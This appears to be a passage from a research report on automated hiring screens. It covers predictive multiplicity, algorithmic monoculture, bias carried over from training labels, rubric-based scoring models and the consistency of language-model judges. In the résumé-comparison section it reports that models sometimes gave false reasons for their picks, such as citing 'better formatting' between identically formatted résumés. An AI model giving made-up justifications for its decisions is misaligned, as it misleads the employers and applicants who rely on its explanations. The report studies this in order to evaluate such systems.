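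## What changes when one classifier replaces many reviewers?

When a single trained classifier screens every application, no applicant gets a harsher reader than another. That supports an argument that rubrics have little to offer such a system:

1. Rubrics work mainly by reducing noise.
2. A fixed classifier always gives the same application the same score.
3. A classifier therefore leaves little noise for a rubric to reduce, and the remaining error is systematic.

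The argument is right that a classifier removes most disagreement between reviewers, but it leaves out other things that rubrics do and describes some of the remaining error incorrectly.

### What rubrics do besides reducing noise

Most of the evidence for rubrics concerns agreement between reviewers. But interviews with anchored scales predicted performance better than improved agreement alone can explain, perhaps because writing anchors makes an employer decide what good performance looks like. Rubrics also produce separate scores that someone can check, which is how researchers found the gender gap in the engineering department.

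An employer can train a classifier on past choices without ever saying what makes a good caseworker, and the classifier outputs only a single score. Even a classifier with no noise could therefore lack something that a rubric supplies.

### Same application, same score?

The claim about consistency is nearly true of a fixed model. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether decisions change when the model stays the same but the way a computer runs it changes. They used several small classifiers and two language models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person had a job, from public records. With high-precision arithmetic, the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions were identical on three graphics chips. A faster, less precise setting changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, all close to the cut-off.

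Running the larger language model in a compressed format had a much bigger effect, raising the share of people it selected on the employment task from 45% to 54%. The compressed version also used different software and rounded the model's internal numbers, so arithmetic alone may not explain the change. Still, an employer with a fixed cut-off could start rejecting different people after what looks like a minor technical update.

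A fixed model also doesn't correct for variation in an applicant's performance. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. If someone plays badly after a poor night's sleep, those results count in every application they make to pymetrics employers during that period. With separate interviews, the bad night would probably affect only one.

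### Equally accurate models that disagree

A classifier may give the same application the same result every time, but the office could easily have ended up with a different classifier. The vendor might have trained it on 50 other employees or started the training from a different random seed. If the alternative is just as accurate but gives an applicant a different result, the applicant's outcome depends on chance, as it does when a file happens to be assigned to Reviewer B. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

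*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of predictive multiplicity, both of which compare the chosen model with competitors that are about as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the office switched to a single competitor.

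"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" gives a simple example in which four models classify 100 cases in four groups of 25. Each model gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because every case would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. On real data about whether criminal defendants reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

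Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no prediction only if one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit is high in hiring. A screener with the average validity of a structured interview, 0.42, would put about 36% of applicants in the wrong half, so two such screeners could in theory disagree about as many as 72%.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured how much two models disagreed in a real selection process. They trained both to predict admission to a selective US university, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on that year and the year before. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from past data, the models ranked the admitted one higher 86.9% and 87.8% of the time. Yet when each model sorted the same 19,545 new applicants into ten bands, the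 two put 73.2% of them in different bands. Many of these differences were small, but for about 41% of all applicants the two placements were at least two bands apart.

The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75. Interviewers on the same panel agree about as well, with an average reliability of 0.74, although the two figures come from very different groups of applicants. By this rough comparison, the choice of model affected an applicant's score about as much as the choice of panel member affects an interview score.

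The disagreement seems to have done little harm here. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be luck. The margin of error allows for an effect of about one point, which would matter because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers also read each application, and the university never rejected anyone on the score alone. If an employer does reject applicants for a low score alone, the choice of model affects them much more directly.

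Other studies disagree about how common the problem is. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found it throughout medical AI, where small changes in training altered predictions for individual patients without detectably changing overall performance. But Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models often agreed much more than the theoretical minimum. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. An employer could likewise interview anyone at least one model recommends, though this would mean more interviews.

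An office can check its own system for predictive multiplicity without building thousands of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small but varied set of models gave a good estimate. In one test, the estimate was close to the result from about two million models.

### Is the remaining error systematic?

Suppose two applications both deserve 7 points, and a classifier gives one 5 and the other 9. Running it again produces the same scores, so averaging repeated runs would not correct either score. These errors are closer to the pattern noise of a single reviewer who reads every file and never changes their mind. They are not systematic error in the terms of the error equation, because they average to zero across the two applications.

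If an equally accurate model might reverse the two scores, averaging several models would cancel some of the error, as averaging reviewers does. But averaging would not correct a mistake that all the models learned from the same past decisions. If the office had marked down foreign names for years, every model trained on its records could do the same.

Variation also returns when the vendor retrains the model. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes how individual predictions depend on chance in the collection of the training data, even when the training method stays the same. The two admissions models differed by one year of data, as an office's model might differ from last year's version. The same model still screens everyone who applies in the same round, but a person who reapplies a year later with an unchanged record may get a different answer. This resembles occasion noise on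 a longer timescale. Before switching versions, an office can run both on an old batch of applications and see whose results change.

### Five employers, one model

Suppose a qualified woman applies to five employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five use the same model, that chance is 30%.

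Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. She can expect an average of 1.5 wrongful rejections whether the employers make errors independently or share one model. If their errors are independent, 83% of people in her position would be wrongly rejected at least once, but hardly anyone would be rejected all five times. If they share a model that makes the same decision about her each time, 30% would be wrongly rejected by all five employers and the other 70% by none.

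The example assumes that she sends the same information to all five employers and that they use the same cut-off. It also assumes, unrealistically, that separate screeners make unrelated mistakes. Human reviewers can share a prejudice against foreign accents, and models from different vendors may learn from similar data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made models more likely to fail the same people.

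*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each picked a language model at random to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the shared rejections were not necessarily all mistakes. But the result shows that buying from different vendors does not guarantee applicants anything close to independent chances.

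Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that examples with a fixed cut-off implicitly change the number of jobs. If five employers each have one vacancy, they will hire five people whether or not they share a model. Once the first employer hires its top candidate, the next moves down the list. Sharing a model changes who goes without a job, but not necessarily how many people do.

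This is a good answer to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but it is less help to our applicant, who could be refused every interview while someone less qualified gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan add that a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent work, so the same people wouldn't necessarily be rejected every year, though this is less reassuring when the vendor reuses the same game results for 330 days.

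### Can a more accurate model produce worse hires?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can also lower the average quality of the people hired. In their basic model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm that both can buy.

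If two competing firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own reviewers, it would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than a human reviewer, losing that assessment can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, in which case both adopt it and make worse hires on average than if both had used human reviewers.

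The result depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. The second firm must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to pass over a good candidate. Some standard models of error satisfy both conditions, but under others sharing a ranking makes no difference.

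The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, average quality fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, it fell from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm would improve hiring even if everyone used it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results improve greatly when firms use the shared scores strategically instead of just following them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it studied. The effect on particular applicants is more worrying than the effect on average quality.

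### Repeated rejection in practice

The pymetrics data are the best test so far with real applicants. Among people who applied to four positions, Bommasani and colleagues found that the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were rejected from all ten. That group is small, but repeated rejection was more common than expected by chance at every number of applications.

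Most of this came from different pymetrics models that used the same game results and probably gave similar weight to the same features. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer, but very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralized screening.

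The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, apart from details such as names and club memberships, while real applicants differ in how well they suit a job. Even careful reviewers working separately would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

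In another test, 495 models screened 939 applicants, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But few people can apply that widely. In a more realistic simulation, people applied to positions that shared some applicants with the jobs they had really applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

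### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one arbitrary rejection does not usually wrong an applicant. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but it doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Racial discrimination, by contrast, wrongs people whether or not it serves the employer.

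They make an exception where an employer has promised to use certain criteria and applicants have relied on that promise. The exception could cover much of the hiring in this report's central cases. The British civil service publishes the behaviors it will score and must appoint on merit, so an applicant there may have a fair complaint about even a single arbitrary score.

For other employers, Creel and Hellman think the moral problem begins when many of them use the same tool, because it can then shut a person out of a large part of the job market. Harm that serious needs a justification, and there is none if the tool relies on accidental patterns in its training data. Even if the tool helps employers, that benefit may not justify severe exclusion.

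The proposed remedy is to use several models and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model misses only Alice while another misses only Juan. Using the same model for every decision always shuts out one of them, while choosing at random gives both a chance without reducing accuracy.

Choosing at random among several models would restore some of the variation that rubrics are meant to remove. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions, and a public office would find it hard to defend a rejection on appeal if another draw would have led to an interview. Averaging the models would be easier to defend, but employers who all used the same average would again reject the same people.

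### Finding and fixing a shared error

A consistent error is at least easier to find. The engineering department had to wait years for enough people to apply, but an auditor can run a fixed classifier on thousands of applications that differ in only one detail. If the auditor finds a fault, the vendor can correct it for every employer that uses the model. Forty reviewers with slightly different prejudices would each have to be corrected separately, and some would slip back into old habits.

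Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan think discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines the results. They also show that a shared system can preserve independent opinions. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms selected better people when they shared a score that averaged all their separate estimates than when each firm used its own. They did worst with a shared score based on one estimate. In practice, though, someone would have to pay for the separate assessments.

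Auditors also need access to the model, but access alone won't show whether the people it rejected would have done good work. An employer can't find this out if it never hires such people. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to shared algorithms. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options, always picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared the same record, a few early failures could lead them all to avoid the better option. Groups with separate records identified it more often, because one group's bad luck did not affect the others.

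## Can a rubric be built into a trained classifier?

A trained classifier takes no written instructions, so an office can't give it the caseworker rubric directly. The office can train a model on rubric scores instead of past hiring decisions, or have it predict the score for each criterion separately and add up the results. The office can also do without a trained model, because a rubric with fixed weights is already a simple algorithm.

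### Learning from past hiring

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known example of a company training models on its own hiring history. Five people familiar with the project told Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team began work in 2014 on programs that gave applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club. They favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

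The models also gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as the ability to write code. Dastin doesn't specify which outcome the models learned to predict, but this is a general risk of learning from past choices. If successful and unsuccessful applicants could all write code, that skill doesn't distinguish them in the data, even though the job requires it and a rubric would probably list it first.

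Amazon made the programs neutral to the offending terms, but this didn't guarantee that other terms wouldn't have the same effect. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### How a model inherits a penalty

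Return to the two reviewers who each take two points off when an applicant has a foreign name. If the office trains a model on their scores, the label for each application is:

Label = deserved score − 2 × *F*

*F* is 1 for applicants with foreign names and 0 for everyone else. A model that matches these labels perfectly gives a 5 to an applicant with a foreign name who deserves a 7. Such an applicant has to deserve a 10 to reach the cut-off of 8. Testing the model's accuracy on past cases won't reveal the problem, because the office compares the model's scores with these same labels.

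Noise in the labels mostly averages out, as it does on a panel. If similar applications that deserve a 7 received a 9 as often as a 5, a model with enough examples will learn to predict 7.

Suppose the office now deletes the names from its data. It has 200 past applicants, and where they studied has no bearing on the scores they deserve:

| | Foreign name | Other name | Average penalty in the labels |
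|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign degree | 90 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Domestic degree | 10 | 90 | 0.2 |

Without names, the model matches the labels most closely by taking 1.8 points off everyone with a foreign degree and 0.2 off everyone else. Applicants with foreign names then lose 1.64 points on average and the others lose 0.36. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.28, and ten people with other names now lose points because they studied abroad. If the data also include languages spoken and previous employers, the model can predict the penalty more closely, and the gap moves back toward 2.

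It is better to hide names from reviewers before they score, so that their reactions to the names can't affect the labels. Reviewers might still react to a foreign degree.

Companies continue to train models on past outcomes. Four employees of Eightfold, a recruiting software company, compared its model, Match Score, with nine general-purpose language models in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), using about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate and a job. Given one candidate who had succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer, and one who had not, Match Score ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time. The best language model did so 77% of the time. Match Score's selection rate for the least-selected racial group was 95.7% of its rate for the most-selected group, compared with 80.9% for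 the best language model, although GPT-4o treated men and women more equally.

This test counts agreement with employers' past choices as accuracy, so it doesn't show which system would find better workers. Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data, while the language models received only a general prompt, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The small racial gaps do suggest that a model trained on past outcomes doesn't have to repeat Amazon's failure. But more than 60% of candidates passed the test's cut-off, and gaps in selection rates usually widen as a cut-off gets stricter.

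### Training on rubric scores

Rubric scores make better training labels than hiring decisions in several ways. A decision may reflect a budget cut or a remark about someone's energy, while a rubric score is supposed to reflect the stated criteria. An office can also have trained reviewers score old applications, with names removed, to create labels. But the scores still contain the reviewers' shared errors. A model trained on the engineering department's scores could reproduce the department's 0.36-point gap between men and women.

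Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon later tested this approach in *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*. They had 3,174 recent hires at a large technology company record spoken answers to five workplace situations. After a three-hour training session and four weeks of practice, forty psychologists scored the answers for seven skills, such as active listening and decision-making, on anchored scales. The psychologists continued to score benchmark cases every week. The researchers then trained a model to predict the psychologists' average scores from transcripts. They preferred this to predicting job performance directly because they thought it would be easier to explain and to defend in court.

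Even with all this preparation, the reliability of a single psychologist's scores was only 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the skill. One reason may be that everyone in the study had already passed the company's tests and interviews, so they differed less than ordinary applicants would. Liu and colleagues report a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94 for the average scores, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching that level would take about 40 raters, and each participant in the training data had five or six. If one rater's reliability is 0.27, the average of five or six raters' scores has a reliability of 0.65 to 0.69.

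The model's scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with the psychologists' averages for people whose scores were not in its training data. Noise in those averages would limit even an ideal model to about 0.8, so this one captured most of what the psychologists agreed on. It also predicted managers' performance ratings nearly as well as the psychologists did, though neither did very well. Overall scores correlated with those ratings at 0.12 for the model and 0.13 for the psychologists, or 0.23 and 0.25 after corrections for range restriction and noise in the ratings.

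The model also reproduced group differences in the psychologists' scores. The psychologists scored Asian participants 0.43 standard deviations below white participants, and the model scored them 0.50 below. The model's gap was slightly smaller in raw points (0.18 compared with 0.20), but its scores were less spread out, so the gap affected the ranking more. The gap was largest for Asian participants from countries where English is not the main language.

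The psychologists had heard each speaker's accent, but the gap remained when a model scored only the text. If the psychologists had marked people down for their accents, the model could have reproduced part of that penalty by giving lower scores to wording common among speakers with those accents, just as a degree can stand in for a name. The transcription software also got 21% of words wrong for speakers with Chinese accents and 11% for those with American accents. The gap might instead reflect real differences in how well people handled the situations. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the scores predicted performance differently for different groups, but their test had only a 41% chance of detecting a small difference between Asian and white participants.

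Expert scores are expensive, which matters to a small employer. Liu and colleagues trained their model on 1,196 people, each of whom needed at least five ratings. *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought* (Hickman, Liff and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common assumption that such models need thousands of examples. Two of the four researchers work for HireVue, which sells automated interviews.

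### When length stands in for quality

A model can reproduce rubric scores without using the rubric's criteria. The longest record of this comes from automated essay scoring. In the 1960s, the educational psychologist Ellis Page scored school essays with a computer program that used countable features such as length and the number of commas. The program agreed with human markers about as well as they agreed with one another, even though the markers had not been asked to reward commas.

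Length has remained a problem ever since. Hickman, Herde and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*, note that human scores on essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, correlate with word count. Educational Testing Service, which runs the test, has repeatedly redesigned its scoring models to reduce the influence of length. The paper also describes a 2016 study of job applicants' written accounts of their achievements, in which a program matched the human scores about as well as a single judge did. Replacing one of three judges with the program would have saved the employer at least $163,000 a year.

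Hickman and colleagues tested how much length matters. They used recordings of 96 business students in 18 three-minute role-plays, such as a meeting with a police inspector angry about safety at an event. Assessors had rated each performance from 1 to 9 using short checklists of effective and ineffective behavior. The researchers trained ten kinds of model to predict these ratings from transcripts, and the simplest used only the number of words the student spoke.

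Within each role-play, the word-count model's scores correlated with the assessors' at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best of the ten. When the researchers averaged each student's scores over all 18 role-plays, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.79. The word-count model had no information about what anyone said, yet it matched the assessors almost as well as a model with full transcripts.

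Length is sometimes relevant. The assessors' ratings correlated at 0.44 with word count, perhaps because students who dealt with more of the problem had more to say. But some models relied on length more than the assessors did. The scores from one model, built on the language model DistilBERT, correlated at 0.73 with word count. Hickman and colleagues therefore preferred a model that agreed slightly less well with the assessors, at 0.41, but correlated at only 0.38 with word count. Its overall scores correlated at 0.47 with instructors' ratings of the students seven months later, compared with 0.53 for the scores given by the person playing opposite the student.

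A model that relies on answer length may match reviewers' scores more closely without predicting job performance any better. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the correlation between the number of words people spoke and their job performance was −0.01. Applicants can also learn to pad their answers. An office can test whether padding raises scores by adding empty sentences to a sample of old answers and rescoring them.

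The role-plays also show why clear anchors are useful when people produce the labels. Models matched the assessors better on exercises where the assessors agreed more with one another. This is partly because noisy ratings make even a good model look inaccurate. But a model also has little to learn from assessors who don't respond consistently to anything in an answer.

### A separate prediction for each criterion

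A model that outputs only a total score doesn't show which criterion lowered it. An office can instead train a model for each criterion and add up the predictions using the rubric's weights. It can then tell an applicant that, for example, record-keeping was the weak point. It can also compare the predictions for one criterion with an outside measure, as researchers did with article counts in the engineering department.

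HireVue has built a rubric into its models for scoring video interviews by training them on ratings that people made with anchored scales. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues describe separate models for 15 abilities, including adaptability, problem solving and teamwork. Four of the five researchers work for the company. The team hired 30 people to rate recorded answers and gave them frame-of-reference training. The raters worked on one ability at a time, and at least two rated each answer. The training data for each ability came from different interviews, so a rater's impression of one answer could not affect the score for another by the same applicant.

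The models' scores correlated with the raters' average scores at 0.66. When applicants were interviewed again about six weeks later, their two scores for the same ability correlated at 0.72. Across five organizations, the scores had an uncorrected correlation of 0.24 with measures of performance, such as supervisors' ratings and customer satisfaction. This is the same as the uncorrected average for structured interviews with human interviewers, though the jobs and measures differed.

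The scores for different abilities were less separate than the design suggests. They correlated with one another at 0.58 on average, and communication correlated with the rest at 0.74. People who are good at one thing are often good at others. But the models also all used text features from a language model that HireVue had first adjusted to predict communication ratings, so a fluent speaker may have scored higher on every ability. In Liu and colleagues' study, the psychologists' scores for different skills were also closely related, and the model's scores were even more so.

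The caseworker office would therefore have to check that its record-keeping model measures record-keeping. The model's scores should agree more closely with reviewers' scores for record-keeping than with their scores for the other two criteria. Otherwise, all three scores reflect the same general impression, which is the halo effect that separate scoring was meant to prevent.

HireVue also added a penalty to the training for differences between groups. A stronger penalty reduces agreement with the raters, so two psychologists chose its strength. The remaining gaps were small, at most 0.14 standard deviations, but the raters' own scores also differed little between groups on average. The penalty doesn't distinguish an unfair gap from a real one. It would help in the foreign-name example, where both groups deserved the same scores, but an office usually doesn't know whether they do.

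### The rubric as the model

Fixed weights turn criterion scores into a decision without any training. The American psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how well this can work in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He used the test scores, college grades and college selectivity of 111 psychology graduate students to try to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate them.

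When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the total correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. When he instead used regression to estimate the best weights from data, the correlation was 0.38 on students outside that data. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, though that figure is based on only 23 students.

In another study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other graduate students' grades from ten facts about them. Their predictions had an average validity of 0.33. Formulas that imitated each judge's usual weights reached 0.50, because they applied those weights the same way every time. This is an early case of a model outperforming the people who supplied its labels. But the judges' particular weights seem to have added little, since random weights with the right signs reached 0.51 and equal weights reached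 0.60.

Exact weights often matter less than people expect. Dawes notes that if two measures are unrelated, a total that double-weights the first still correlates at 0.80 with a total that double-weights the second. If the measures correlate at 0.58, as HireVue's abilities do, the two totals correlate at 0.94. Giving record-keeping a double weight may therefore change few decisions. Choosing the right criteria and scoring them well matters more, and Dawes thought people were much better at this than at combining the results.

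Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared a fixed rule with experts' overall judgment of the same people. These are the average correlations with later outcomes:

| Outcome | Fixed rule | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
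| Success in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the rule used. But many of the rules used weights estimated from data, which can predict better in the original sample than with new applicants. Under the strictest correction for this, the rules' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. A rubric with equal weights is closer to the rules in five job-performance samples, where researchers added or averaged the scores. In all five, the rule's correlation was higher than the experts', by 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 overall.

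Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) observe that practitioners seldom combine information mechanically, although doing so matches or outperforms overall judgment. In 1979, Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to screen applicants, but all four then used personal judgment to choose among those who passed.

Trained weights have an advantage when there is enough good data. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients that Dawes also reports, predictions from regression correlated with diagnoses at 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. He says regression needs at least roughly 15 to 20 cases per measure, so an office with three criteria could meet that minimum with 60 employees. It would still need a reliable record of how well those employees did the job.

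## Does a rubric make a language model screen consistently and accurately?

A fixed rule can turn criterion scores into a decision, but a person or a program must first read the applications and assign those scores. A language model can do this with the rubric in its prompt. Models usually give an application similar scores when they score it again, but the scores vary more when the wording of the prompt, the order of the candidates or the layout of a résumé changes. There is little evidence about how much the rubric itself helps.

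### How a rubric goes into a prompt

For the caseworker job, the prompt would contain the three criteria, the descriptions of a 0, a 2 and a 4, the applicant's answers, and an instruction to score each criterion. The office could also add sample answers with their correct scores. An essay-marking prompt in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) includes a description of a six-point scale and an instruction for the model to rely heavily on examples of real student work. Other prompts describe the scores in much less detail. On the five-point scale for interview answers in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 5 is defined only as a "perfect answer" with "all good examples".

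*Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compares 27 versions of one marking prompt, which combine three levels of detail in the criteria, three amounts of advice about using the scale, and three procedures: giving a mark directly, judging each criterion first, or choosing a grade band first. The models' agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a prompt that works well in one hiring office may not work in another.

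A language model produces a score the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. Suppose that for a candidate's answer about record-keeping, the model gives a probability of 60% to "3", 30% to "2" and 10% to "4". A setting called temperature controls how the program picks among these scores. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most likely score, so the answer gets a 3 every time. At a temperature of one it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the answer gets a 2 in about three runs out of ten.

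### Repeated calls

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which models gave the same verdict on a second run more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. This variation is a form of occasion noise, and it is much easier to reduce than a human reviewer's because the office can lower the temperature or average several runs.

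*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small, older OpenAI models by having them score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. About 45% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging seven runs of the first model or three of the second would raise reliability above 0.90, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, nine of twelve other models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the remaining three needed two.

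But averaging runs of one model doesn't remove that model's bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the researchers write that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". They found that each model's scores were off in a direction of its own, and that changing the temperature barely moved a model's average score.

Different models can disagree substantially even with identical criteria. *AutoScreen-FW* had three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3) judge whether 1,655 résumés from a Japanese job-hunting site were of high or low quality, and the models disagreed on 39% of them. Random verdicts would have produced disagreement on 75%, so the models agreed far more often than chance, but an applicant's result still depended heavily on which model read the résumé. GPT-5.1 gave the highest scores on all three of the rubric's dimensions, which is level noise of the kind found on human panels.

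### Choosing between two résumés

Since employers can't see how rejected applicants would have done the job, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tests models on invented résumés. The researchers collected 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications for each. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The stronger résumé in each pair therefore has all the qualifications of the weaker one and at least one more.

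Nine models then compared the pairs and could choose either candidate or neither. The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding details, such as names, that have nothing to do with the job. For these pairs, the correct answer is to choose neither. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Correct when candidates differ by one qualification | By two | By three | Correct on equal pairs (software jobs) |
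|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |

The ranges reflect which of two models wrote the résumés. The larger commercial models did well, and most of their errors were failures to choose either candidate. About 90% of GPT-5's errors were of this kind, which implies that it chose the weaker candidate in fewer than 1% of pairs. An office could send the undecided pairs to a human reviewer, though many screening systems require the model to pick a candidate.

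The results for Gemma and Llama show why both equal and unequal pairs are necessary. Gemma was nearly as good as GPT-5 when candidates differed by two or three qualifications, but it usually picked a winner even when there was no difference. Llama seldom made that mistake, but it often declined to choose when one candidate was clearly better. When models wrongly picked one of two equal candidates, they sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when both résumés were formatted the same way.

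GPT-5's accuracy on equal pairs was lower for nurse practitioner jobs, at 84%, and was 92% for software résumés based on real ones posted on Reddit. On the Reddit-based résumés, its accuracy on unequal pairs also fell, from 94% to 87%. Real hiring is harder because it can require trade-offs. One applicant for the caseworker job may be better with clients and the other better with rules, and the office then needs weights to decide between them. No pair in this test requires such a trade-off, so the results can't show whether a model would apply a rubric's weights correctly. They show that a model detects when a relevant qualification is missing, but not that it can predict who will do good work.

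The researchers also tested two rewordings of their prompt that kept its meaning, one written by a person and one by a language model. GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 94% of pairs with all three versions, while Gemma fell from 96% to 69% with the human rewording. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was steady on unequal pairs, but on equal pairs it was 95% with the original prompt, 72% with the model's rewording and 85% with the person's. An office that rewords its prompt after testing it should therefore test it again.

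### Which candidate comes first

Comparing candidates also makes the result depend on the order in which they appear. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick one, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Most earlier studies found that models favor whichever item comes first.

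*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite with résumés. It tested four models that anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When the models saw four résumés at once, they were most likely to pick the strongest, but its chances were best when it was listed last and declined the closer it was to the top.

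An office therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first candidate has an advantage. It can run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie, which doubles the number of calls to the model. It can also have the model score each application separately, as a rubric normally requires.

### The same qualifications in a different layout

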